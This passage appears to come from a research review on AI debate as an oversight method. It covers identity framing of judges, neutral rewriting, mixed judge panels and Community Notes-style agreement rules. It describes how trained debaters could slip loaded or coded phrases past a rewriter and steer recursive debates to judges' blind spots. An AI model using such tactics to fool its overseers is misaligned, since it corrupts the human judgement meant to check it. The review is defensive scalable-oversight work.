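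A neutral rewriter could remove signs of which side a speaker is on, so the more useful comparison here is between the expected advocates and no advocates. The gap was 0.83 with the expected advocates and 0.57 with none, a fall of about a third. But the advocates appeared in a separate wave of the study, so other differences between the waves could account for some of this. Within that wave, the fall was similar. When both advocates were equally close to the reader's own values, the gap was 0.50, which is 0.33 lower than with the expected advocates, with a margin of error of about 0.24.

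Either way, more than half of the gap remained, and it was still at least three times as large as the gap among people who had read no arguments. Rewriting would probably do little to reduce this remaining gap, whether it comes from group loyalty or prior beliefs.

The comparison with debate is loose. A photograph and a list of books reveal much more about a speaker than "folks like us" does. The arguments without advocates were not perfectly neutral either, since the one for vaccination included the word "illogical" to describe an objection. Participants also rated risks and benefits, which don't have a single correct answer, so the experiment measures disagreement, not accuracy.

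A single word can have a large effect when it names the thing people are deciding about. In another experiment, psychologists asked 337 Americans to choose between two airline tickets. The dearer one included a charge to pay for reducing carbon dioxide. Some participants read that this was a "carbon tax" and others that it was a "carbon offset", and the explanations were otherwise identical. This is how many chose the dearer ticket:

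| Party | "Offset" | "Tax" | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% | 1 point |
| Independents | 63% | 37% | 13 points |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% | 16 points |

One label favours the more expensive ticket and the other favours the cheaper one, so half the difference corresponds closely to F. An earlier study of 245 people and four kinds of product found the same pattern. Among Republicans, 53% chose the more expensive product when the charge was called an offset and 13% when it was called a tax, although the two descriptions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge.

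The psychologists also asked people to list their thoughts as they decided. With the "tax" label, Republicans tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket first, and then of fewer reasons for the other one. In a follow-up, the psychologists told participants which reasons to list first. When this reversed the order participants would naturally have used, the party difference disappeared. But only 46% of the Republicans asked to start with reasons for the tax did so, and the main analysis left out the rest. If the order of people's thoughts does explain the label's effect, debate might weaken that effect even without a rewriter, because the judge hears reasons for both sides whatever she thinks of first.

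These choices were hypothetical purchases, so the 16 points may not apply to verdicts about facts. But they show that F can be large for one party and almost zero for another when only one word changes.

### A direct test of neutral rewriting

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested a method much closer to neutral rewriting. They took ten opinion headlines, each with a line of description, from MSNBC, a liberal US news channel, choosing those that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotive words with milder ones. In one headline, Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism", and "a license to discriminate" became "a permission to discriminate".

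In the first study, 176 Republicans each read all ten headlines, some in their original wording and some rewritten. The rewriting made no difference to how much they trusted a headline, whether they thought it told the whole story, or how willing they were to consider the view it presented. A separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side noticed a small change, rating anti-conservative bias at 59.4 out of 100 in the rewrites and 63.1 in the originals.

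In the second study, the model could restructure whole sentences. It rewrote the same headline to say that Trump's "recent stance" was "viewed as permitting discrimination". These versions did increase conservatives' trust and willingness to engage, and liberals did not react against them. But the prompt had asked for "a conservative communication style", so the model was adapting the text to its audience, which is close to what a debate safeguard is supposed to prevent. A strict implication check would also reject the new headline, because it weakens the original claim that the order licenses discrimination to a claim that somebody thinks it does.

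The two studies therefore give little support for neutral rewriting. The lighter edit, which was meant to keep the claims intact, had no effect on readers, and the edit that worked changed the claims to suit one group. Some wording might still keep the original claim and be equally acceptable to both groups, but Feroz and Kunst did not test any.

They also had AI models play the participants, giving each simulated person the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real one. In the first study, all six models predicted that the milder words would help. The models also predicted that the deeper rewriting would work best on people who identified strongly as conservative, but the human readers showed no such pattern. Experimenters who test neutral rewriting on AI judges with political personas could therefore easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

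### How well software neutralizes text

Research on automatic neutralization began with much smaller edits. Pryzant and colleagues collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each showing a sentence before and after an editor made it more neutral. They trained their software mostly on cases where the editor had changed a single word. One version works in two stages. A detector first gives each word i a probability pᵢ of being biased. The software represents the word as a list of numbers, hᵢ, and adjusts it before a second component writes the new sentence:

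hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢv

Here v is a learned signal that means "change this word". If a word's probability pᵢ is near zero, the word stays roughly as it was. A person can also set the probabilities by hand to choose which words the software changes.

This version made exactly the same edit as the Wikipedia editor 45.8% of the time. Human raters scored its change in bias at −0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the editors' own changes. But some of its edits were bad. It changed "exploitation" of leased labour to "actions", which left a sentence that hardly makes sense. When a user selected the word "massacre", the software replaced it with "incident", which leaves out that people died.

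General-purpose language models can rewrite whole passages, but they tend to change too much. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 biased sentences from the same Wikipedia collection. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many other changes, and it added more words than it cut, whereas the editors mostly cut. Members of the public still preferred GPT-4's versions, and 70% rated them more neutral than the editors'. In a debate, however, such additions would attribute words to a debater who didn't say them.

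Finding the bias was harder than fixing it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked three models whether an edit was biased or neutral, accuracy with the best prompt was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. Giving the models Wikipedia's full policy made no significant difference.

A model also seems to be a poor judge of its own rewriting. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite biased paragraphs from crime news using three prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-4o mini rated 86.4% of the most biased paragraphs as free of bias after rewriting, but human raters agreed for only 44.8%. Some of the remaining bias may have come from which facts the journalists chose to report, and rewording would not remove that.

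*AutoJourn* (2026), a system for writing and editing news, has a button that neutralizes biased sentences. Its rewriting models cut the probability of bias by 82% to 85% according to an automatic detector, but the results of Kuo and colleagues suggest that people would see less improvement. The rewrites also share nearly all their wording with neutral reference versions, but this is weak evidence that they preserve meaning, since one missing word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence. Pryzant and colleagues found that a similar word-overlap score correlated at only 0.16 with people's ratings of whether the meaning had survived.

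Most of these models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer careless mistakes. But better models may still differ on what counts as neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four models rate the neutrality of articles from both encyclopedias. All four gave matching scores to 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of those from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its Grok models. Their scores were usually within one point of each other, but a rewriter has to make distinctions that small.

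### What rewriting can cost

Strong words sometimes carry information. If A says that cloth masks do "dramatically" worse, the word may be an exaggeration or the only sign that the difference was tenfold rather than 10%. The best edit would replace the word with the number, but a rewriter that can use only what A wrote may not have the number, and deleting the word then makes a large effect sound small. Removing hedges also changes the argument, since shortening "may fit better on some faces" to "fits better" makes B's claim easier to refute. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) quotes a passage from Wikipedia's policy that covers part of this problem, stating that editors must sometimes balance nonjudgmental language against clarity.

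Some questions are about values. Whether schools should have required masks depends partly on whether cloth blocks aerosols, but also on how much it matters that children can see each other's faces. An argument about that needs words like "unfair" and "harmful". If the rewriter removes them, the debate may narrow to aerosols, which favours whichever side has the better laboratory results. For questions like this, the rewriter could keep values that support a reason and remove only appeals to group membership, such as "people like us", though the two often appear in the same sentence.

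On other questions, there is no neutral word. A rewriter could call a carbon charge a "tax," but that word put Republicans off in the airline experiment, and "offset" may strike somebody else as a euphemism. "Charge" sounds safer, but it might hide that payment is compulsory, if it is. Using both "tax" and "offset" would show the judge that the label is disputed, but it would also bring back the word that the rewriter was supposed to remove.

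If the rewriter has a political slant, it can bias the debate in ways neither debater can answer. It might change "shows" to "claims" in arguments that favour one party but leave "shows" alone in arguments for the other. The judge would see two neutral-sounding texts and couldn't tell that one had been weakened more than the other. An experimenter could test for this by writing pairs of arguments that differ only in which party they flatter, and comparing how much the rewriter removes from each. Using several rewriters from different companies might help if their biases differ.

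Training creates a further problem, because the debaters can learn what gets past the rewriter. Suppose it catches 79% of loaded phrases, borrowing GPT-4's figure for Wikipedia edits, and a debater tries ten phrases that each have an independent chance of surviving. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

If a loaded phrase gets past the rewriter and sways the judge, training will make it more common. A rewriter that catches 79% of loaded phrases at the start of training may catch far fewer by the end, because the debaters have stopped using the ones it recognizes. The developer could keep updating the rewriter, but someone would first have to notice each new phrase, which is hard when it sounds neutral to everyone outside the judge's group.

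### Facts chosen for their group associations

A debater can appeal to a judge's identity without loaded words by choosing facts that already mean something to the judge's group. Suppose the US Army and a university in California ran equally good laboratory tests, and both found that cloth masks work less well. The debater can cite the Army's test to a conservative judge and the university's to a liberal one. Both sentences would be accurate and neutrally worded. The rewriter also has a good reason to keep the laboratory's name, since the judge may need it to decide how far to trust the result.

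The experiment's argument against HPV vaccination was similar. It claimed that vaccinated girls would be more likely to have sex, and to have it without a condom. This is a claim about consequences in ordinary language, and it is relevant if true. But it also touches on the sexual norms that Kahan and colleagues expected to divide their participants, and rewording it would not remove that association without changing the claim.

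Such associations also don't follow automatically from the subject. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the recommendation that all US children get the hepatitis B vaccine caused no controversy. Over 90% of children nationally were getting it during the same years that state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine. A debater could therefore make a new vaccine sound divisive by comparing it with the HPV vaccine, or routine by comparing it with the hepatitis B vaccine. Each comparison might be accurate. A rewriter that looks at one sentence at a time would find nothing to change, because the slant comes from the debater's choice of comparison.

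The rewriter could try to correct this by adding the missing comparison, but then it would be making an argument of its own. If it removed both instead, the judge might lose useful evidence about how a similar policy had worked.

### Letting debaters contest a rewrite

One way to address the worry about lost content is to let the debaters check the rewriter's work. Before the judge sees anything, each debater would receive the rewrite of its own argument and either approve it or contest a particular change. B would notice that the tape was missing, because its case depends on it. The opponent could also object if loaded wording remained or if the rewriter had added a claim. This check uses the debaters' competing interests, much as debate itself does, and they only have to point to a specific change.

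A debater also benefits from contesting good rewrites. If "folks like us" wins votes, A has an incentive to claim that the phrase is essential. In one of the mathematics experiments, the critic learned to reject correct solutions along with wrong ones, and a debater might contest rewrites of its arguments just as indiscriminately. A limit of two or three objections per debate would help, as would a small reward penalty for each failed objection. The penalty would have to be small enough that B still objects when the rewriter deletes something important.

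A separate arbitrator, who doesn't vote on the debate, could read both versions and rule on objections to the rewrite. The judge shouldn't do this, because she would see the wording that the procedure is meant to keep from her. Many of the rulings would be easy, even on a divisive topic. For example, whether the rewrite still mentions the tape has little to do with anybody's politics. But if the debaters disagree about whether to call a charge a "tax" or an "offset", the arbitrator has to make the same kind of judgement as the rewriter, and her own politics may well affect it.

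## Judge panels that mix opposed groups

A mixed panel combines the verdicts of several judges from opposed identity groups, usually by majority vote, so that each judge's leanings matter less. The hope is that an appeal that wins over one group will leave the other unmoved or even put it off. This method does not change the debaters' wording, so it removes nothing a judge might need.

The closest experiment so far is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three people with differing beliefs were right slightly more often than single judges, but the groups' accuracy depended heavily on which belief two of the three members held.

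### When opposed biases cancel

The case for voting starts from the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If judges are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them. But if they are each right less than half the time, voting makes them less accurate.

For three independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

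p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose each judge in the mask debate, liberal or conservative, picks the right answer 65% of the time when nobody uses framing. The formula gives 0.27 + 0.44, or about 72%. Now suppose Debater B, who argues for the false answer, adds a frame that lowers conservatives' accuracy to 40% and doesn't affect liberals.

| Panel | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Any three judges, no frame | 72% |
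| Three conservatives, with the frame | 35% |
| Two conservatives and one liberal, with the frame | 47% |
| One conservative and two liberals, with the frame | 60% |

The 47% is the sum of two cases. Both conservatives are right in 16% of debates (0.4 × 0.4), which is already a majority. Exactly one of them is right in another 48%, and the liberal casts the second correct vote in 65% of those debates, which adds 31%.

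Mixed panels are clearly more accurate than a panel made up entirely of B's target group. But neither mixed panel gets back to 72%, because unaffected judges reduce the error without cancelling it. Restoring accuracy requires the frame to push liberals the other way. If it irritates them so much that their accuracy rises to 90%, a panel with two liberals is right 88% of the time and a panel with two conservatives 59%. If the extra seat is assigned at random, the average is 74%, slightly better than with no frame. To break even, liberals would need to reach about 88%, a gain of 23 points, which is almost as many as the conservatives lose.

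Even then, the biases cancel only on average. A panel with two conservatives cannot get back to 72% accuracy even if its liberal member is always right, because the two conservatives are wrong together 36% of the time and outvote her.

Adding more judges is a weak remedy. If the frame has no effect on liberals and each group has half the seats, the average judge is right 52.5% of the time. That is above half, so larger panels do better, but a panel needs about 125 judges to get back to 72% accuracy. If conservatives have two thirds of the seats, the average judge is right 48% of the time, and expanding the panel from 3 judges to 99 lowers its accuracy from 47% to 37%.

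With the same numbers, B wins 28% of debates before a panel of three if it doesn't use the frame. The frame raises this to 65% if all three judges are conservative, 53% if two are, and 40% if one is. A mixed panel therefore reduces B's gain from framing, but training would still favour it. B gains nothing on average only when the frame repels outsiders about as strongly as it attracts insiders.

Real frames don't always seem to push opposed groups in opposite directions. In the experiment on HPV vaccination, swapping the advocates' sides did so by almost equal amounts for the two cultural groups, which is the ideal case for a mixed panel because the shifts nearly cancel. In the airline experiment, calling a charge a "tax" put off many Republicans and made almost no difference to Democrats. A mixed panel can only dilute the effect of a label like that.

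All of these figures assume that judges make mistakes independently, but judges who read the same debate will share some mistakes. If one debate in five contains an error that every judge would miss, no panel can be right more than 80% of the time, whatever its size or mix. The overlap is greatest when all the votes come from a single judge. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from their judge model, which averaged out its random errors but not its consistent ones, and a solver with no opponent learned to exploit those.

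### The argument for juries against judge hacking

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes the theoretical case for panels. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a disputed claim into smaller and smaller parts until they reach one the judge can check. According to Carro and colleagues, who set out to test the proposal, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

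Recursion makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the mask question breaks down into twenty checkable parts, and a judge has a partisan blind spot about one of them, such as whether a government laboratory reported its particle counts honestly. This would be tolerable if the parts came up at random, but the debaters influence which part the judge checks, so a dishonest one can steer the dispute to the blind spot every time. Adding judges from another group helps if they don't share the blind spot, because the debater then has to find a part on which most of the panel is wrong.

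A panel can do well on the average question and still be exploitable if its majority reliably errs on even one question within the debaters' reach. Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard robustness in this worst case as crucial. They also predict that majority voting will preserve any error that most judges share, and that enlarging the panel won't help.

They leave open several questions about how to design the jury, including whether jurors' confidence is accurate enough to weight their votes, what kind of diversity matters, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury. UK AISI lists much the same questions in its agenda, asking whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted responses, or letting raters discuss their preferences first, would improve the training signal.

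### Three people instead of one

Carro and colleagues offer initial evidence on all of these points. They recruited about 690 people, kept 507 after exclusions, and asked them questions on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and nuclear fusion. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. Each judge then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research and given up.

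Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated the narrower question, each arguing for one of the two answers. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words and received no information about the judge's beliefs. The judge then answered the question again.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the improvement came from those who had begun with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half. In consultancy, with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

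The researchers formed the panels after the debates, by putting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their individual answers as votes. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the true general belief, and in the other half most had started with the false one.

| Groups of three | Majority vote, before → after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before → after debate |
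|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |
| Most members began with the true belief | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Most members began with the false belief | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |

Both overall gains are about 19 points and statistically significant (p = 0.028). They measure how the debate changed the groups' verdicts, but measuring what voting adds requires a comparison with single judges. Of the 324 participants in the three experiments that supplied the votes, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Voting after the debate was therefore about 4 points more accurate than the average individual.

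Much of the rest of the 19-point gain comes from the groups' lower starting point. Before the debate, the average judge was right slightly less than half the time, and the groups' votes were right only 43.1% of the time. The jury theorem predicts this drop, because voting makes accuracy worse when independent judges are each right less than half the time. After the debate, the average judge was right more than half the time, and the groups' votes were more accurate still. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time should produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, and Carro and colleagues found 62.5%. With only 72 groups, though, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the result fits the theorem but doesn't show that a vote of three beats a single judge.

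It is even harder to tell which of the two ways of counting votes is better. Confidence weighting, which gives more weight to judges who are surer of their answers, got 47 groups right, compared with 45 for the other method. The individual answers support weighting more strongly. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same analysis.

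Giving more weight to confident judges could easily do harm once debaters appeal to identity. After consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 but their accuracy did not improve. If a phrase like "folks like us" has a similar effect on the group it targets, confidence weighting will give the most weight to the judges whom the phrase misled. Carro and colleagues' debaters made no such appeals, so their data don't show whether this happens.

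### Talking it over

In another of the experiments, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it by text chat in small groups for three to ten minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though after correction for multiple tests this gain could be due to chance. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, with seven people switching from the right answer to the wrong one and six switching the other way. The discussion still raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

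A third arrangement put one person in a chat with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, an increase that could also be due to chance.

Older work on people is more favourable to discussion. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, asked Republicans and Democrats factual questions on which the parties tend to give different answers. Participants then saw estimates from other members of their own party and could revise their own. Both accuracy and agreement between the parties improved, so judges from a single group don't necessarily make each other less accurate. However, these participants exchanged numbers, which people can adjust a little at a time, while a debate judge has to pick one of two answers. Also, nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead the participants.

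*On racial diversity and group decision making* (Sommers, 2006) studied real conversation among mock juries, some all white and some racially mixed, that considered the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information, partly because white jurors cited more facts from the case when they sat on a mixed jury. White jurors also made fewer errors on mixed juries. They were more lenient towards the defendant even before discussion began, which suggests that knowing who else is on the panel may be enough to change how people judge.

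That effect could not have appeared in Carro and colleagues' chats, because participants didn't know who they were talking to. A developer could easily test for it by telling half of the judges that people from the opposing group will read the same debate and vote on it. A mock trial has no known correct verdict, so Sommers's results concern the quality of jurors' reasoning, not whether they reached the right answer.

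### Panels of AI models

Panels of people are slow, so any developer who used them in training would want AI judges to cast most of the votes instead. Carro and colleagues' results on this substitution are discouraging, with one exception.

Most of the AI panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters. A prompt told each copy to hold either the true or the false general belief, and one side always had a majority of one. The verdict usually depended on which side had the extra judge. In panels of three, the majority vote after the debate was right 95.5% of the time when most judges held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when most held the false one. Overall, these panels were right 53.8% of the time, little different from 50.5% before the debate. In panels of seven, split four to three, the figures were 91.9% with a true-belief majority and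 20.7% with a false-belief majority.

Weighting the seven votes by confidence reduced the effect of which side held the extra seat. With weighting, panels with a true-belief majority were right 81.3% of the time, and those with a false-belief majority were right 42.9% of the time. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Judges told to hold the false belief tended to be less confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so weighting reduces the influence of judges whom the debate has corrected.

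Part of this may be an artefact of the prompts. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to its assigned belief may be giving more weight to the first instruction. People who sincerely held false beliefs changed their minds much more often than the model judges did.

When the copies discussed the debate, judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the rules required the panel to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

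Conformity may do harm because minority judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a mistake. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. This difference could be chance, but panels of seven showed the same pattern (16.5% against 8.6%).

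Forced agreement had the worst results of any method. Accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels with a true-belief majority. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. That happened in 4.1% of panels, which could account for most of the overall fall. Still, a panel that can't reach a verdict gives a developer little to train on.

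Panels whose members differed were the exception. The researchers drew these judges from five models by three companies and gave each one a random set of personal characteristics, including religion, race, gender and being a lifelong Democrat or Republican. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges from 50.9% to 48.1%. Outnumbered judges also changed their answers more appropriately in the varied panels, where 11.1% of those who started with the right answer gave it up and 27.8% of those who started with a wrong answer adopted the right one.

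The experiment varied the models and the personal characteristics together, so it can't tell us whether mixing political groups produced this result. The varied panels were already more accurate than the copies before the debate (61.3% compared with 50.5%), partly because their members did not take on the false belief as fully. Carro and colleagues also never had the varied panels vote without discussion, the arrangement that worked best for people.

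*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found little benefit from AI juries in a simpler task, in which small language models checked answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against a reference solution, with no opposing debaters. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three strong models added only about 0.06 points, which would be expected if the models mostly fail on the same answers. Having the judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise them lowered accuracy in every set-up tested.

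### How far the results apply to identity

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because people have weak prior beliefs about them. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will not lose friends by changing her mind. The two kinds of judge in this experiment disagreed because they had guessed differently, so they may have moved towards the truth more readily than members of opposed political groups would.

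The debaters also argued for fixed answers without adapting to anyone. So the experiment tests how panels cope with judges' existing wrong beliefs, not with framing that targets those judges. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe average performance, not the worst case that concerns Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist in the subjects checked them.

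A direct test would use the mask debate, or others like it, with committed liberals and conservatives as judges. The experimenter would show B's frame to some panels and the plain argument to others, and vary which group holds the extra seat. If the frame moves the two groups in opposite directions by similar amounts, their votes should cancel as in the favourable example above. If it moves only one group, the panel will also need another safeguard.

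### Recruiting the panel

The most obvious drawback of a mixed panel is its cost. Carro and colleagues paid solo judges about £17 an hour. At that rate, if judging takes twenty minutes, 10,000 debates cost about £57,000 with one judge each and £170,000 with three. Balancing the panel can raise the cost further on contested topics, because suitable judges are harder to find. Rahman and colleagues surveyed almost ten people for every judge they used in their COVID-19 debates.

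Training a model to predict the verdicts would spread this cost over many more debates. Training a separate predictor for each group and combining their votes would be sensible, since a single model of the average judge cannot show where the groups differ. The predictors would need verdicts from real members of each group, because AI models playing conservatives predicted conservative readers' responses poorly in the headline experiments.

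Choosing which groups to represent is harder. A panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, which seems right for a debate about masks, could still consist entirely of parents. It would then offer no protection against B's reply in the running example, which appeals to parents by mentioning fitting a mask "on a wriggling child the way our families have". Representing every combination of groups is impractical, because three divisions with two sides each already produce eight kinds of judge, and each further two-sided division doubles the number.

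The developer could choose which groups to include by running pilot debates with a broad sample of judges, calculating the framing effect F for each group, and reserving seats for the groups that respond most differently. They would need to review this choice regularly, because training would reward debaters for finding divisions that the panel doesn't cover.

Equal representation can lower accuracy even when nobody uses framing. In Carro and colleagues' data, groups in which most members began with the true belief finished at 83.3%, so replacing some of those members with people who began with the false belief would have made the verdicts worse. A developer who knew which group was right could leave the other one out, but then she would hardly need the debate. When she doesn't know, a mixed panel reduces errors on questions where her preferred group is wrong, though it also loses some accuracy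 where that group is right.

### Errors that every group shares

Mixing opposed groups on a panel does not correct mistakes that members of every group make. Liberals and conservatives may both trust a laboratory test of masks because it has precise numbers, and both may overlook that the masks were taped down. They may also both prefer long arguments or confident speakers, and a trained debater can exploit these preferences without mentioning anyone's identity.

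*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* changes the design of the debate instead of the choice of judges. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One debater tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, while the other tries to refute it and may also tamper with some of the answers the procedure relies on. A true statement that survives deliberate tampering should also survive a similar number of honest mistakes. A mixed panel might complement this design by reducing the fraction of errors to a level the procedure can tolerate. But the limit on errors has to hold for the questions that come up in the debate, and a debater that can steer towards questions the panel gets wrong will make them more common.

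### Debaters who appeal to both groups

A debater facing a mixed panel can also try to appeal to both groups. B could praise independent families in one paragraph, for the conservatives, and community sewing circles in the next, for the liberals. If each appeal lowered its target group's accuracy to 40% and the other group ignored it, the panel would be right only 35% of the time, no better than three judges from a single group.

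Having every judge read the same transcript gives some protection, because each side sees the appeals made to the other. Suppose an appeal lowers its target group's accuracy by 25 points but raises the other group's by 10, by making them more suspicious. If B appeals to both groups, each loses 15 points, and a panel that was right 72% of the time does no better than chance. The panel stays at 72% only if the two effects are equal. The protection disappears if judges can question the debaters in private, because B can then tell each judge something different. Every judge on a mixed panel should therefore see all questions and answers.

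Coded language is harder to guard against because it attracts one side without alarming the other. Training against a mixed panel can push a debater toward such phrases and away from "folks like us", which outsiders notice immediately. A developer might find coded phrases by looking for wording with a large F in one group and an F near zero in the other, then asking members of the first group what it meant to them.

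## Counting a verdict only when opposed groups agree

With a majority vote, a debater can win by swaying one group and picking up a single vote from the other. A cross-group agreement rule blocks this by accepting a verdict only if judges from both opposed groups support it. Like a mixed panel, the rule leaves the debaters' wording unchanged, but it discards the whole debate when the groups disagree.

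Nobody appears to have tried this rule in AI debate. The best evidence comes from Community Notes, the system through which users of the social media platform X attach corrections to misleading posts. Unlike debate judges, Community Notes raters see a short text with no opposing reply, and they judge whether it is helpful rather than which of two answers is true. But X has applied a version of the rule to hundreds of millions of ratings, many of them on subjects that would also divide debate judges.

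### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring model, which they built when X was still Twitter. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

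The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how much more generous they are than that. A viewpoint is a position on a line, with zero in the middle. Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Note helpfulness is the part of a note's ratings that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide which notes to publish.

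The software has no labels for who is liberal or conservative. It adjusts the numbers for leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint until its predictions fit the ratings, which places people who rate notes alike close together. It also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for leniency and helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can, so a note needs support from people with different viewpoints to get a high helpfulness score.

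Suppose a post claims that a mask cut from a T-shirt filters as well as a surgical one, and two notes correct it. The first begins "Anyone who trusts science knows", while the second just reports the laboratory test. Ten people rate each note. Liberal raters have a viewpoint of −1 and conservative raters +1, nobody is unusually lenient, and the overall mean is 0.2.

| Note | Liberals who rate it helpful | Conservatives who rate it helpful | Total | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
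|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who trusts science" | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Laboratory test only | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

A simple vote would tie the two notes. In the model, a liberal's predicted rating of the first note is 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and a conservative's is 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, which matches what they said. The second note averages 0.8 in both groups, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (The penalties would shrink these numbers somewhat.)

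*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X's basic criterion for showing a note is a helpfulness score above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Only the second note would appear under the post. X has added more models and filters over the years, but each model still places viewpoints on a single line.

### Whether the published notes help readers

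Wojcik and colleagues tested the model on random samples of Twitter users. Some saw a potentially misleading post alone, some saw it with a note, and others rated how helpful the note was. Among 7,387 respondents in December 2021, those who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw no note. Notes chosen under the previous rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. Respondents also rated the model's notes more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

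The 41% is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose between models. In April 2022 they surveyed 15,935 people about 46 new notes, and the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. The reduction may be smaller partly because this survey included notes that scored too low for publication. In a separate trial on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

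Later findings on how posts spread are mostly consistent with this. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) describes a study of 237,180 annotated posts and their reposts, which found that notes slow a post's spread but often arrive after its most viral stage. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. This delay would matter much less in training debaters.

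These studies measure what readers believed and shared, not whether the notes were true. On accuracy, researchers often cite a 2021 experiment by Allen and colleagues, in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers on contested news. That result supports having both groups judge, but the experiment did not test whether requiring them to agree improves accuracy.

Because the true helpfulness of real notes isn't known, Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness they had set themselves. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the code published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. In larger simulations with ratings as sparse as on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80%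 of those published were unhelpful. A debate developer could avoid some of these errors by asking judges about their politics directly instead of inferring their politics from a few votes.

### The notes that never appear

According to IBTimes' *'Stuck In Limbo'*, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined all 1.76 million notes in X's data from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90% were never published. The publication rate for notes in English fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025.

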